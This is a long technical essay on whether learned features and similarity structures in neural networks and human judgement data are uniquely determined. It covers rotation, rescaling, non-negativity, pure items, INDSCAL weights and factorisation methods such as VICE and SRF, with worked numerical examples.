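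A feature's contribution to the difference between two classes' scores stays the same under all the changes described so far. In the example, the second feature favours q over p by 1 and the first favours neither, whether we count penalties or rewards. If a feature has been split, the contributions of its copies add up to that of the original. We can therefore say that a feature raised the score of q relative to p by 1, but not that the input lost a point for a feature that p lacks, because that depends on whether we count penalties or rewards. Changing the scale or number of features also leaves the total score unchanged, but the probabilities determine that score only up to a constant.

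### What a stricter layer can fix

The designer of a Tversky layer can remove much of this freedom by fixing vector lengths. Giving every feature vector length 1 fixes c, and doing the same for inputs and prototypes fixes t. Fixed lengths also restrict M to rotations and reflections, and they rule out half-size copies. A bank could still contain every feature twice, with θ, α and β halved, but this leaves the proportion of shared features unchanged. We can then compare θ/α between two layers that follow the same convention. The ratio's value still depends on the convention, since with the product, a length of 10 instead of 1 would make it ten times smaller.

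Doumbouya and colleagues found that normalising the vectors to a fixed length generally made ResNet-50 more accurate on MNIST but lowered the success rate on XOR from 34 to 27 per cent. In Verskyt, normalisation is optional and off by default.

The choice of formula also affects which decompositions are equivalent. The minimum preserves the ratio of θ to α, while the product rules out splitting a single feature. But using the minimum can worsen performance. In Doumbouya and colleagues' fine-tuned, untied GPT-2 condition with ignorematch, the best output layer with the minimum had a perplexity of 38.80, worse than both the linear layer and the best layer with the product. In the tied condition trained from scratch, however, their best model used the minimum.

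When several layers share a feature bank, any rescaling has to apply to all of them at once. Sharing doesn't fix the scale, because each layer can compensate with its own θ, α and β. But all the layers have the same scale, so we can compare θ/α between them and say, for example, that it is twice as large in one layer as in another. The case that shared features are real properties of tokens is also somewhat stronger if the same vectors work in many layers.

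Even with these measures, penalties can still be exchanged for rewards under softmax. The measures also don't guarantee that training produces the same features each time, since two layers may satisfy every convention and still divide the inputs differently.

### Testing explanations by retraining

Researchers can test this by training the same network with several random seeds, matching the features across runs and comparing the explanations. A similar test applies to sparse autoencoders, since their latents can change with the seed.

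Experiments could start with a classifier whose backbone is frozen. The Tversky layer then receives the same input vectors in every run, so any disagreement between runs comes from that layer. Later runs could retrain the whole network. The layer should keep vector lengths fixed, and features with nearly parallel vectors should count as one.

In the later runs, researchers should match features by their amounts on held-out inputs rather than by their vectors, which M can change. The general reason, given by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, is that a measure of similarity between representations should ignore transformations that leave the model's output distribution unchanged. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related method for ordinary networks, which normalises the parameters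 and then compares layers by their neurons' activation signatures on sampled inputs. For Tversky features, one could correlate each feature's positive amounts in one run with those of every feature in another, and choose the pairing with the highest total correlation.

The researchers should then compare the runs on claims that could hold across equivalent decompositions. For each input, they could calculate how much each matched feature contributes to the difference between the two highest-scoring classes, and check whether the runs agree on the largest contributions. Random pairings of features would provide a baseline. As a control, they could apply the exact changes above to a copy of one trained layer. If the procedure works, the copy and the original should agree perfectly.

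Disagreement between runs would need careful interpretation, because retrained networks seldom compute exactly the same function. Theorems that guarantee equal representations up to a linear transformation assume that two models assign equal likelihood to the data, and *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* points out that models rarely do so in practice. Researchers should therefore report how often the runs' predictions agree and separately analyse the inputs on which they agree. If two runs give nearly the same probabilities for an input but attribute those probabilities to different features, the explanation describes one training run rather than the task.

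Nobody appears to have published such a test for Tversky layers. Doumbouya and colleagues trained their XOR layers with nine seeds per setting, but compared only how often the runs succeeded, not which features they learned. Their conference poster gives accuracies with a margin of variation, which suggests repeated runs on images, but it doesn't compare features either. Training time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a Tversky ResNet-50 took just under three hours to train on NABirds using four GPUs, and ten seeds would take little more than a day.

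## Rotation and rescaling in ordinary embeddings, and what removes them

Unlike a Tversky layer, which has an explicit list of features even if training doesn't determine that list uniquely, ordinary embeddings have no such list. To say what two inputs share, a researcher must first choose the axes along which to measure features, and the dot products between the embeddings don't determine which axes to choose.

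### The same similarities from different features

Suppose a network represents two objects as (4, 3) and (3, 4), and we read each entry as the amount of a feature. Rotating both vectors clockwise by about 37 degrees replaces (x, y) with (0.8x + 0.6y, −0.6x + 0.8y).

| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| First object | (4, 3) | (5, 0) |
| Second object | (3, 4) | (4.8, 1.4) |
| First with itself | 16 + 9 = 25 | 25 + 0 = 25 |
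| First with second | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24 + 0 = 24 |
| Second with itself | 9 + 16 = 25 | 23.04 + 1.96 = 25 |

On the original axes, the objects share two features, which contribute equally. On the rotated axes, they share one feature, and the second object also has a distinctive feature. The similarities are the same in both cases.

This works for any number of objects. If the representations are the rows of a matrix X and Q is a rotation or reflection, then QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Conversely, two sets of vectors with the same dot products must be related by a rotation or reflection, a classical result that *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) uses in its proofs. The dot products therefore determine the vectors only up to rotation and reflection.

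Requiring non-negative amounts, so that features can only add to a similarity, doesn't make the features unique. We can turn the original vectors by up to 37 degrees in either direction before an entry becomes negative, and every angle in between gives different feature amounts. Turning them as far as possible the other way gives (1.4, 4.8) and (0, 5), so the distinctive feature now belongs to the first object. With a third feature, the vectors could also be (√24, 1, 0) and (√24, 0, 1), which gives each object its own distinctive feature.

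Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, rotated the representations in one layer of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The total squared difference from the original numbers eventually reached about 700,000, while the normalised table of dot products stayed the same to machine precision. Han argues that the coordinates have no meaning of their own because the next layer can undo the rotation, and also cautions that the layers of a real transformer can absorb only some rotations exactly. A network may therefore have special axes, but we can't find them from its dot products.

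### Rescaling and the dispute over cosine similarity

Rotation at least leaves similarities alone. In 2024, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus of Netflix Research described a freedom that changes them. Their result concerns recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the two. If the rows of A are the user vectors and the rows of B the item vectors, the predictions are ABᵀ. For any diagonal matrix D with positive entries,

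(AD)(D⁻¹Bᵀ) = ABᵀ

If training penalises only errors in the predictions and the size of the predictions, it has no reason to prefer one D to another.

Suppose the two entries of a film's vector stand for romance and comedy. A romantic comedy is (1, 1), a pure romance (1, 0) and a pure comedy (0, 1). The romantic comedy has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the others. Multiplying the first entry of every film by 10 and dividing the first entry of every user by 10 leaves all predictions the same, but the romantic comedy then has a cosine of 0.995 with the romance and 0.10 with the comedy. Dividing the films' first entries by 10 instead, and multiplying the users' by 10, reverses the two values. The predictions therefore don't determine which film the romantic comedy resembles more. Using dot products between films instead of cosines doesn't help, because they change too.

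The result depends on the penalty. If training instead penalises the squared lengths of the user vectors and the item vectors separately, stretching one set increases its penalty, and only one relative scaling of the two sets minimises the total. Rotations still leave the total penalty unchanged.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the algebra but blames the training objective rather than the cosine, and proposes keeping every item vector at length 1 throughout training. Normalising only after training doesn't solve the problem, because the arbitrary rescaling D has already affected the vectors' directions. Bouhsine claims to prove that, when the lengths are fixed during training, any D other than the identity would give at least one item vector a length other than 1.

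The proof has a gap, because changes in different entries can cancel. For example, the items (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0. Multiplying all first entries by √1.5 and all second entries by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1, since 1.5/2 + 0.5/2 = 1, but changes the cosine to 0.5.

A rescaling that multiplies the squared entries by r₁, …, r_k preserves every length if r₁b₁² + … + r_k b_k² = 1 for every item b. All the r's must equal 1 if and only if the table of squared entries has rank k, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. Anyone with the embeddings can check this condition, and a large catalogue will usually meet it. But the predictions also allow changes that blend entries, because any invertible matrix can replace D. Fixed lengths reduce these changes to rotations and reflections only if the products of pairs of entries,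 including the squares, are also linearly independent across items. This requires at least k(k + 1)/2 items, or 5,050 for vectors with 100 entries.

Bouhsine's remedy therefore works for cosines when there are enough items and they are varied enough. The case for it is stronger with contrastive methods such as CLIP, which compute their training loss from cosines, so changing the cosines generally changes the loss. Even then, the remedy fixes the similarities without determining how they divide into features. For example, the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4), divided by 5, have length 1 however the axes are rotated, so requiring length 1 doesn't single out one set of axes.

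*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) extends the argument to hidden layers. Cain trained a small network on images of digits, multiplied its hidden representations by an invertible matrix and applied the inverse in the classifier. All predictions stayed the same, but cosines between representations changed by 0.13 on average. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, the average change was 0.05.

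Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. For the digits, the average Jaccard overlap (the number of neighbours in both lists divided by the number in either) was 0.72. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 neighbours, so about 16 per cent of neighbours changed, not 28 per cent as Cain reads it.

These experiments confirm that predictions don't determine cosines. They don't show how much cosines vary between networks that people train in practice, because Cain chose the matrices and inserted them after training. The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cain, like Steck and colleagues, identifies cosines that the predictions don't determine, and Bouhsine describes a way of training that removes most of this ambiguity.

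Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. Whitening multiplies the representations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over all representations h. The dot product of h and h′ becomes hᵀΣ⁻¹h′, which is the same for all networks whose representations are related by an invertible matrix. But whitening gives every direction equal weight, including those in which the representations barely vary. The similarities also depend on the sample of inputs. If there are only as many inputs as dimensions and their representations are linearly independent, every pair of different inputs has a similarity of zero. Whitening also leaves the rotation of the vectors undetermined.

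### What equal outputs determine

If two networks have equal scores and meet the full-rank conditions of Lee and Kondor, their last representations can differ only by an invertible matrix like Cain's. Equal scores mean that Λγ(x) = Λ*γ*(x) for every input x, where γ and γ* are the two representations and Λ and Λ* are the output weights. Because Λ* has full rank, we can solve for γ*(x) as a fixed matrix times γ(x). That matrix is invertible because Λ also has full rank and the representations span the space. If the output layers include constants, the representations may also differ by a constant vector, which makes the relation affine.

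For networks that produce probabilities through softmax, Nielsen and colleagues give a diversity condition. They choose one input and one label as reference points, then subtract the input's vector from those of the other inputs and the label's vector from those of the other labels. If the representation has M entries, each set of differences must contain M linearly independent vectors, which a researcher can check by computing ranks. The condition requires more than M labels. Nielsen and colleagues consider this easy to meet in GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

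VGG-16 fails this condition because its representation has 4,096 entries and it has only 1,000 classes. Its class probabilities depend on at most 999 independent directions of the representation, so at least 3,097 directions have no effect on them. Those directions still affect the dot products that Mahner and colleagues used to simulate odd-one-out choices. Another network could therefore give the same probabilities as VGG-16 but make different choices.

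Trained networks never have exactly equal outputs, so it matters what happens when outputs are close. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two networks' probabilities can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, while their representations remain far from any linear relation. They start with a network that places each group of inputs near the vector of the correct label. A second network has the same arrangement but with the labels in different positions, so dogs might lie next to cats in one network and next to lorries in the other.

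Lengthening the label vectors makes both networks more confident. For a picture of a dog, each then assigns nearly all the probability to "dog", and the divergence approaches zero. The inputs' representations haven't changed, so the two arrangements are as different as before. The information about a dog's neighbours lies in the tiny probabilities of the wrong labels, and the divergence gives these almost no weight. The same construction shows that two classifiers can both reach almost zero training loss and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues also found substantial dissimilarity between some equally good networks trained on CIFAR-10.

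Their alternative distance compares differences between log probabilities, scaled by how much they vary, so it takes unlikely labels into account. If two networks are close by this distance, their representations are guaranteed to be similar up to an invertible matrix. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. Lee and Kondor likewise report that when two networks' outputs approximately agree, their representations must approximately agree up to a linear map, with an error that depends on how well the output weights separate the directions of the representation.

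Similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar performance either, because performance also depends on the layers that use the representation. Han restored the representations of a corrupted language model until they matched the original's almost perfectly, scoring about 0.99 on CKA, a measure that compares similarity matrices. The model's perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the original's.

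### Different similarity matrices for the same function

In Cain's experiments, a researcher distorts the representation, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that a much more natural change can also alter the similarity matrix. Their simplest model encodes a direction on a circle with four neurons, whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron responds in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, and does not respond if the cosine is negative. The only free parameter is an offset φ, which rotates all four preferred directions together.

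If four test inputs lie at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, then with φ = 0 each input activates one neuron, and different inputs have a similarity of 0. With φ = 45 degrees, each input activates two neurons equally and shares one of them with each neighbour, so neighbouring inputs have a similarity of 0.5. In general, the similarity of neighbours is sin φ cos φ. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly for every φ, so the offset φ makes no difference to this task. But if we treat the neurons as features, φ determines whether neighbouring inputs share a feature.

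The dot products change because turning the preferred directions rotates the inputs, not the four-dimensional representation. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the similarity matrix stays the same only if a single orthogonal matrix maps every old representation to its new one. They found the same problem in networks trained on images, where the symmetry was not explicit in the pixels. Random updates or a penalty on activity could make the similarity matrix drift during training.

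The equivalence holds only for tasks that respect the symmetry. If upright images matter more than tilted ones, the offset matters too. The choice of test inputs can also hide or exaggerate the effect. A difference between two networks' similarity matrices is therefore better evidence that the networks differ in function if it persists when researchers shift all the test inputs along the symmetry.

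### Items that have only one feature

Some sets of items do fix the axes. One such set consists of the objects (4, 3) and (3, 4) and two new items, (1, 0) and (0, 1), provided that amounts must still be non-negative. The new items have a similarity of 0 with each other. Two non-negative vectors have a dot product of 0 only if they share no features, so with two features in total, each new item must have one feature and lack the other. The axes can then be swapped but not otherwise changed. The new items' similarities to the old ones, 4 and 3 for one and 3 and 4 for the other, then determine the amounts, and the rotated account no longer fits.

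The same argument works for k features. Suppose a non-negative matrix X with k columns and rank k reproduces the similarities, and that for each feature some item has only that feature. Any other non-negative matrix with k columns that reproduces the similarities must equal XQ for some orthogonal Q. Because of the single-feature items, XQ can be non-negative only if every entry of Q is non-negative, and an orthogonal matrix with no negative entries can only reorder the features.

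The number of features has to equal the rank. If we allow a third feature in the example, (1, 0) can become (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 1) can become (0, 0, 1). This splits the first feature into two that always occur in the same proportion, and every similarity stays the same.

Wang and colleagues use pure items in their uniqueness theorem for contrastive learning. Contrastive learning raises the dot product between altered versions of the same image and lowers it between unrelated images. The usual losses depend only on dot products or distances, so rotating all the representations together doesn't change the loss. Wang and colleagues add a ReLU at the end of the network to make the features non-negative.

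Their theorem, which they prove for the spectral contrastive loss, supposes that each image belongs to one or more of m latent classes, hidden groups that may be finer than the labels. It has three conditions:

- The two images in a matching pair come independently from the same latent class, so that P(x, x′) = Σ P(c)P(x|c)P(x′|c), summed over the classes c.
- For every latent class c, some image x belongs to it alone, so that P(c|x) = 1.
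- The number of features k equals m.

The best solution is then unique up to the order and scale of the features, and the feature for class c has the value P(c|x)/√P(c). If k is larger than m, Wang and colleagues suggest filling the spare features with zeros. That gives a best solution, but not the only one, because a feature can also be split, with part of it held in a spare feature.

Nobody observes the latent classes, so a researcher can't verify these conditions before training, but checking a fitted solution is easier. If the solution reproduces a similarity table of rank k exactly with k non-negative features and contains a pure item for each feature, then by the argument above no other non-negative account with k features exists. Real fits are approximate and their small values are rarely exact zeros, so in practice the check can only make uniqueness plausible.

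In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 90 per cent of the features were zero for any given image. They also measured how much information each feature carried that the others didn't. On ImageNet-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, the ten best features scored 5.93 with the constraint and 0.79 without it, so the constraint made some features much more distinct. The average over all features was almost the same, at 0.48 with the constraint and 0.47 without it. Testing the uniqueness claim itself would require matching features across training runs, which these experiments didn't do.

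### When every item is a mixture

Pure items may not exist. A table of similarities between inputs and prototypes can also use different vectors for its two sides, which allows more transformations than rotation. Qi, van der Heijden and Prins (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models*, review the conditions for such tables. They write the table as MH, where each row of M gives how much of each of K features an item has, and each row of H describes one feature. For any invertible matrix S, MS⁻¹ and SH give the same table, and they are another solution if both are non-negative.

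One example is a survey table that counts men and women by how they rated their own health. Men make up 54.8 per cent of the people in "very good" health, 50.5 per cent of those in "good" health and 37.9 per cent of those in "very bad" health. With two features, we can describe the mix of men and women in the "good" group either as about 75 per cent "very good" and 25 per cent "very bad", or as 50.5 per cent "all men" and 49.5 per cent "all women". Both descriptions are non-negative and fit exactly.

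Separability selects the first account. It requires M to contain, for each feature, an item with only that feature, and the ranks of MH, M and H must all equal K. The solution is unique under these assumptions, but the second account shows that a solution without pure items may fit equally well. So finding a separable solution for an asymmetric table like this one doesn't rule out the alternatives. Pure items did rule them out for similarities among the items themselves, because M and H were then transposes of each other.

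Minimum volume relaxes separability. It chooses the H with the smallest det(HHᵀ), which packs the features as tightly as possible around the data. Qi and colleagues cite a theorem that this makes the solution unique if the three ranks equal K, the rows of M sum to 1 and M is "sufficiently scattered". The last condition has two parts:

1. By adding non-negative multiples of the items' rows in M, we can produce every non-negative vector x with x₁ + … + x_K ≥ √(K − 1)‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x.
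2. No rotation or reflection of the axes, apart from reordering them, leaves all the items' amounts non-negative.

For three features, we can plot each item's proportions as a point in a triangle whose corners are pure items. The first part of the condition then requires the outline of the points to enclose the circle inscribed in the triangle. With two features, the inequality holds for every non-negative vector, so the condition again requires pure items.

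Minimizing volume can't distinguish between rotated solutions for a symmetric similarity table, because rotation leaves the volume unchanged. For example, the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) span an area of 7, and so do their rotated versions, (5, 0) and (4.8, 1.4). Uniqueness for such a table instead depends on the second part of the condition. If the number of features equals the rank, solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection, and the non-negative account is unique if and only if reorderings are the only such changes that keep every amount non-negative.

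A small change in the amounts of each feature can decide whether the features are unique. Suppose six items have amounts (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 1), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) of three features. Replacing every amount t with 2 − t keeps all the similarities the same, but the first two items become (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 1). These items originally shared one feature and had one distinctive feature each, but now they share two and have no distinctive ones. If we instead change every 2 in the original amounts to a 3, the items satisfy both parts of the condition, so their features are unique up to order, although every item is still a mixture.

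A researcher can check the condition on a fitted M, but the computation becomes hard when there are many features. The first part of the condition gives a quick test, since each feature must be completely absent from at least K − 1 items and an embedding with no zeros therefore fails. The condition is also in question for methods that recover non-negative dimensions from human or simulated choices, because a good fit doesn't show that the items are scattered enough.

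### Judges who weight the same dimensions differently

Several similarity tables for the same items can fix the axes without any non-negative features. Carroll and Chang introduced this idea in 1970 as individual differences scaling, or INDSCAL. All judges share the same dimensions, but each gives them different weights. The squared dissimilarity of x and y for judge i is

d_i(x, y)² = w_i1(x₁ − y₁)² + w_i2(x₂ − y₂)² + …

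The same principle works for dot products. Suppose one judge gives both features of the objects (4, 3) and (3, 4) a weight of 1, and a second judge doubles the weight of the first feature. The second judge's similarities are 41 for the first object with itself, 36 for the pair and 34 for the second object with itself. On the rotated axes, the objects are (5, 0) and (4.8, 1.4). The first axis needs a weight of 41/25 = 1.64 to produce the 41, but that weight gives the pair a similarity of 1.64 × 24 = 39.36 instead of 36. Only the original axes can explain both judges with a change of weights.

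Suppose judge i's table of dot products is XW_iXᵀ, where W_i is a diagonal matrix of positive weights and the columns of X are linearly independent. The dimensions are unique up to order, sign and scale exactly when no two of them have proportional weights across the judges. Two judges can be enough. If two dimensions do have proportional weights, we can rescale them until their weights are equal for every judge, and then rotate them into each other without changing any table. The same holds for distances once we centre X, since moving all the points together changes no distance.

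Both requirements are easy to check on fitted values, although nearly proportional weights will leave the axes poorly determined. The assumption that the judges share dimensions and differ only in their weights is harder to check. A good fit to many judges supports it, most strongly when there are many more similarities than parameters.

Rebaudo, Llanos and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing*, apply a model of this kind to brain responses to the four tones of Mandarin, with a separate table of distances for each of 14 Mandarin speakers and 14 English speakers. The weights remove the freedom to rotate, and a later step aligns the order and signs of the dimensions. Even a well-determined dimension, such as one for pitch height, has the same ambiguity as "male" and "female" in the distinctive-features model, since two low tones may share "low"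 or both lack "high".

Researchers could treat several networks, or several layers of one network, as judges. But the representations in networks with the same outputs may differ by any invertible matrix, which can mix dimensions as well as reweight them. Researchers would therefore first have to test whether a common set of dimensions fits all the networks about as well as separate sets do.

### Features that never vary independently

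Coding features as present or absent doesn't remove the problem if some combinations of features never occur. *Solving Non-identifiable Latent Feature Models* (Suzuki, Takahashi and colleagues, 2018) studies representations of the form X = ZW. Each row of Z uses ones and zeros to show which of K features an item has, and each row of W is the vector that a feature adds to the representation. These vectors may point in any direction, including close to each other.

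Suppose the features are "cat", with vector c, and "mammal", with vector m. Every cat is a mammal, so the representation of a cat is c + m, and that of a dog is m. At least two other pairs of features give the same representations.

| Features and their vectors | Cat | Dog | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (c), mammal (m) | both | mammal | mammal |
| Cat (c + m), other mammal (m) | cat | other mammal | none |
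| Mammal (c + m), other mammal (−c) | mammal | both | mammal |

The dog has one feature fewer than the cat in the first account and one more in the third. In the second account, the two animals share no features, but they can have a high dot product because the vectors c + m and m overlap. Additive clustering would exclude the second account, because only shared features raise similarity in that model.

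Suzuki and colleagues prove that such ambiguity arises whenever one feature implies another or two features never occur together, as with "male" and "female". In either case, there are at least three equivalent solutions. A feature that every item has adds more ambiguity, because any other feature can then be replaced by its complement. With ten other features, these replacements alone give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equivalent solutions.

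The features are unique up to order if the rows of W are linearly independent and all 2^K combinations of features occur among the items. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is very hard to meet. The 1,854 objects in the study by Mahner and colleagues are enough to cover all combinations of ten features, but not of eleven. Twenty features would require more than a million items.

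Suzuki and colleagues also show that, if the rows of W are linearly independent, the solution is unique exactly when no invertible matrix U, apart from one that reorders the columns, turns Z into another table of ones and zeros. Searching for every such U is difficult, but it is easy to check a fitted Z for pairs of features that never occur together, or pairs where one feature occurs only where the other does. If there is such a pair, the solution isn't unique. A solution without one may still not be unique, because the ambiguity can involve more than two features.

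Their own method starts from a fitted solution, moves through equivalent ones and selects the one with the highest prior probability, so the choice depends on what the researcher assumed about features beforehand. More items help only if they contain the missing combinations of features. For example, no amount of data will supply a cat that isn't a mammal, although there are mammals that aren't cats.

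## Recovering dimensions from similarity judgements

Researchers commonly look for the features behind a set of similarities by fitting the data with non-negative amounts of each feature, then examining the features that result. Psychologists developed this approach for human choices and now also apply it to networks. They call the features dimensions because every item has an amount of each, though it is often zero.

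### From choices to dimensions

Data from the odd-one-out task consist of choices rather than scores. The standard model gives each object i a vector y_i of non-negative weights, one for each dimension. The probability that i and j are the most similar pair in a triplet with k is

P = exp(y_i · y_j) / [exp(y_i · y_j) + exp(y_i · y_k) + exp(y_j · y_k)]

Suppose the dimensions are "musical instrument" and "yellow". A violin has weights (2, 0), a guitar (1.5, 0.5) and a lemon (0, 2). The dot products are 3 for violin and guitar, 1 for guitar and lemon, and 0 for violin and lemon. The probability of being the odd one out is then 84 per cent for the lemon, 11 per cent for the violin and 4 per cent for the guitar.

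Fitting the model means searching for weights that make the observed choices probable. SPoSE, which Hebart and colleagues applied to human choices in 2020, estimates a single number for each weight. VICE, a Bayesian version that Muttenthaler and colleagues published in 2022, estimates a mean and a variance for each weight. Mahner and colleagues used VICE for people and VGG-16. They began with 150 dimensions and a prior under which most weights are close to zero and a few may be large. The fit balances making the choices probable against staying close to this prior, and a ReLU sets negative weights to zero. During fitting, they removed dimensions on which fewer than five objects had a weight reliably above zero, which left 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16.

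The preference for small weights helps to fix the axes, since rotating the vectors changes how many weights are near zero. Take the objects (4, 3) and (3, 4) again, and suppose we penalise the sum of all weights. The weights sum to 14 on the original axes. Rotating the vectors to (5, 0) and (4.8, 1.4) lowers the sum to 11.2, so the penalty favours this solution. But rotating them the other way, to (1.4, 4.8) and (0, 5), also gives 11.2. The penalty has reduced a continuous range of solutions to two, which differ in which object has the distinctive feature.

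The choices also can't reveal a feature that every object has in the same amount. If we add a dimension with a weight of 1 on the violin, the guitar and the lemon, each dot product rises by 1 and the probabilities stay the same. A prior that favours small weights will remove such a dimension, even if the network represents the feature strongly.

Each of VGG-16's simulated choices records only which similarity score in a triplet is highest, so the size of the fitted weights doesn't come from the size of the network's scores. The 20 million simulated triplets are also fewer than one in 100,000 of those possible with 24,102 photographs. This information was still enough for the fitted dimensions to reproduce most of the variation in the network's original similarities.

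### What VGG-16's dimensions describe

Mahner and colleagues asked 12 people to label the network's dimensions. For each dimension, people saw a grid of 30 images, with the highest-weighted images in the top row and lower-ranked ones below, and each person suggested up to five labels. Some dimensions received semantic labels such as "food-related", others received visual ones such as "round" or "green", and some combined the two. For the human dimensions, the researchers reused labels that people had earlier given to the most similar SPoSE dimensions.

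Two members of the laboratory then classified every dimension as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. They agreed on 82 per cent of the classifications, and a third rater settled the rest. Only 5 of the 68 human dimensions and 6 of the 70 network dimensions were unclear. By these ratings, VGG-16's dimensions were more visual than people's. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learns to match images with text. In VGG-16, the bias was stronger in the earlier layers than in the layer next to the output.

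A label describes the images at the top of a ranking, and those images may have something else in common. To test the labels, the researchers needed to measure the dimensions in new images. They used linear regression to predict each dimension from VGG-16's next-to-last layer, which explained more than 75 per cent of the variance for every dimension. They then ran three checks:

- They used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights influential parts of an image, to find the regions that raised a dimension.
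- They searched for images with extreme values of a dimension, using a network that generates pictures.
- They altered the colour, shape or background of images and observed how the predicted dimensions changed.

The results largely agreed with the labels. The altered images provide the best evidence, because colour and shape often occur together in ordinary photographs. These experiments change the photograph and measure the dimension, but they don't test whether the dimension affects the class that VGG-16 assigns. Testing that would require changing the dimension inside the network and observing the output.

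Comparing the dimensions with human ones exposed errors that these checks had missed. Correlations between matched human and network dimensions reached 0.80 for the best pairs but were much lower for others. One matched pair seemed to represent animals. The human dimension was high for animals in general, but the network's was very low for some animals and high for cages, mesh and natural objects. Similarly, a human dimension for string-like things was matched with a network dimension that also included other thin or curved objects. Explaining a similarity in VGG-16 by saying that two photographs share "animal" might therefore be wrong, even though the label fits the dimension's top images well.

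To find out which dimensions matter for choices, the researchers removed each dimension in turn and recorded the change in the predicted probabilities for 10 million triplets. The dimension with the largest effect was most often semantic for people and visual or mixed for VGG-16. Because the researchers removed the dimensions from a fitted model of the choices, the results hold for the network only as far as that model represents it correctly.

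### Factoring the similarity matrix directly

A researcher who already has a table of similarities does not need to simulate choices. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents SRF, a method that fits the table directly. SRF approximates the similarity matrix S by WWᵀ, where each row of W holds the non-negative weights of one item. This has the same form as additive clustering, except that items can belong to a cluster to varying degrees.

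SRF minimises the squared error over the pairs for which there are data:

½ Σ M_ij (S_ij − w_i · w_j)², with every weight at least 0

Here M_ij is 1 if the researcher has the similarity of i and j, and 0 if it is missing. Missing pairs do not affect the fit, and after fitting, w_i · w_j predicts their similarities. The usual alternative is to fill the gaps before fitting, for instance with the median. In simulations, SRF predicted missing similarities better than two such methods at nearly all levels of missing data.

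To choose the number of dimensions, SRF hides some known similarities, fits the rest and checks how well it predicts the hidden ones. But the entries of a similarity matrix constrain each other. Suppose a single dimension produces every similarity, and item 1 has a similarity of 4 with itself, 6 with item 2 and 2 with item 3. The weights must be 2, 3 and 1, so the similarity of items 2 and 3 has to be 3, and hiding it tests nothing. The same problem arises with more dimensions once enough pairs are known, and a model with too many dimensions can then predict the hidden pairs as well as a model with the correct number.

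To address this, Mahner and colleagues discard part of the table before testing, keeping just enough pairs to preserve 90 per cent of its main structure. This probably doesn't remove the problem. For the human odd-one-out data, each training set contains 65 per cent of the pairs, or about 1.1 million similarities. A model with 35 dimensions has about 64,000 free parameters, and the paper proves that, without noise, roughly one suitable pair per parameter is enough to determine the missing pairs near a solution. The evidence for the procedure therefore comes from simulations with a known number of dimensions, where it was more accurate than two standard rules, the scree test and parallel analysis.

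The simulations also tested whether SRF finds the right dimensions when given the correct number of them. It did so accurately when each item had only a few dimensions. Noise reduced accuracy only slightly, but accuracy fell as items had nonzero weights on more of the dimensions. This agrees with the theory of uniqueness, since a table with few zero weights allows more rotations.

#### Thirty-five dimensions or sixty-six

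The human choices allow a comparison with SPoSE. Mahner and colleagues first turned these choices into similarities. If a pair appeared in m triplets and people chose it as the most similar pair in c of them, its similarity is (c + 1)/(m + 2). With 4.7 million triplets, a pair appeared about eight times on average, so many of these values are noisy.

SRF selected 35 dimensions and correctly predicted 63.97 per cent of held-out choices. SPoSE, with 66 dimensions, predicted 64.12 per cent. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent. People agreed with one another on 67.67 per cent of repeated triplets, so neither method had much room to improve. For 48 objects, the similarities predicted by each method correlated at 0.90 with separate human ratings.

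This is a success for SRF, but it makes it harder to say how many dimensions people use. Three methods have produced 35, 66 and 68 dimensions from the same collection of human choices. They define similarity differently. In SRF, a dot product approximates the probability of choosing a pair, whereas SPoSE and VICE exponentiate the dot product first. SRF's dimensions may merge several of SPoSE's, or the two sets may divide the objects along different lines. Both possibilities are consistent with the near-equal accuracy.

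Mahner and colleagues argue that a modest error in the number of dimensions does little harm, but their proof doesn't establish this because it gives only a lower bound on the resulting error. If the true number is r* and the researcher uses r, the relative squared error in the weights is at least (1 − (r/r*)^¼)² under the paper's assumptions. With twice the correct number of dimensions, the error is at least 3.6 per cent, but it could be far larger.

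#### Fit and stability across data sets

The researchers also applied SRF to brain recordings, word associations and the image representations of CLIP. They refitted SRF to each data set 30 times from random starting weights. To avoid counting accidental matches as agreement, they matched dimensions between runs using half the items and measured the agreement on the other half.

| Data | Items | Dimensions | Variance explained | Agreement between runs |
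|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human arrangements of faces, bodies and objects | 92 | 2 | 67% | above 0.99 |
| Human ratings of animals | 120 | 10 | 90% | above 0.99 |
| Human odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 61% | 0.96 |
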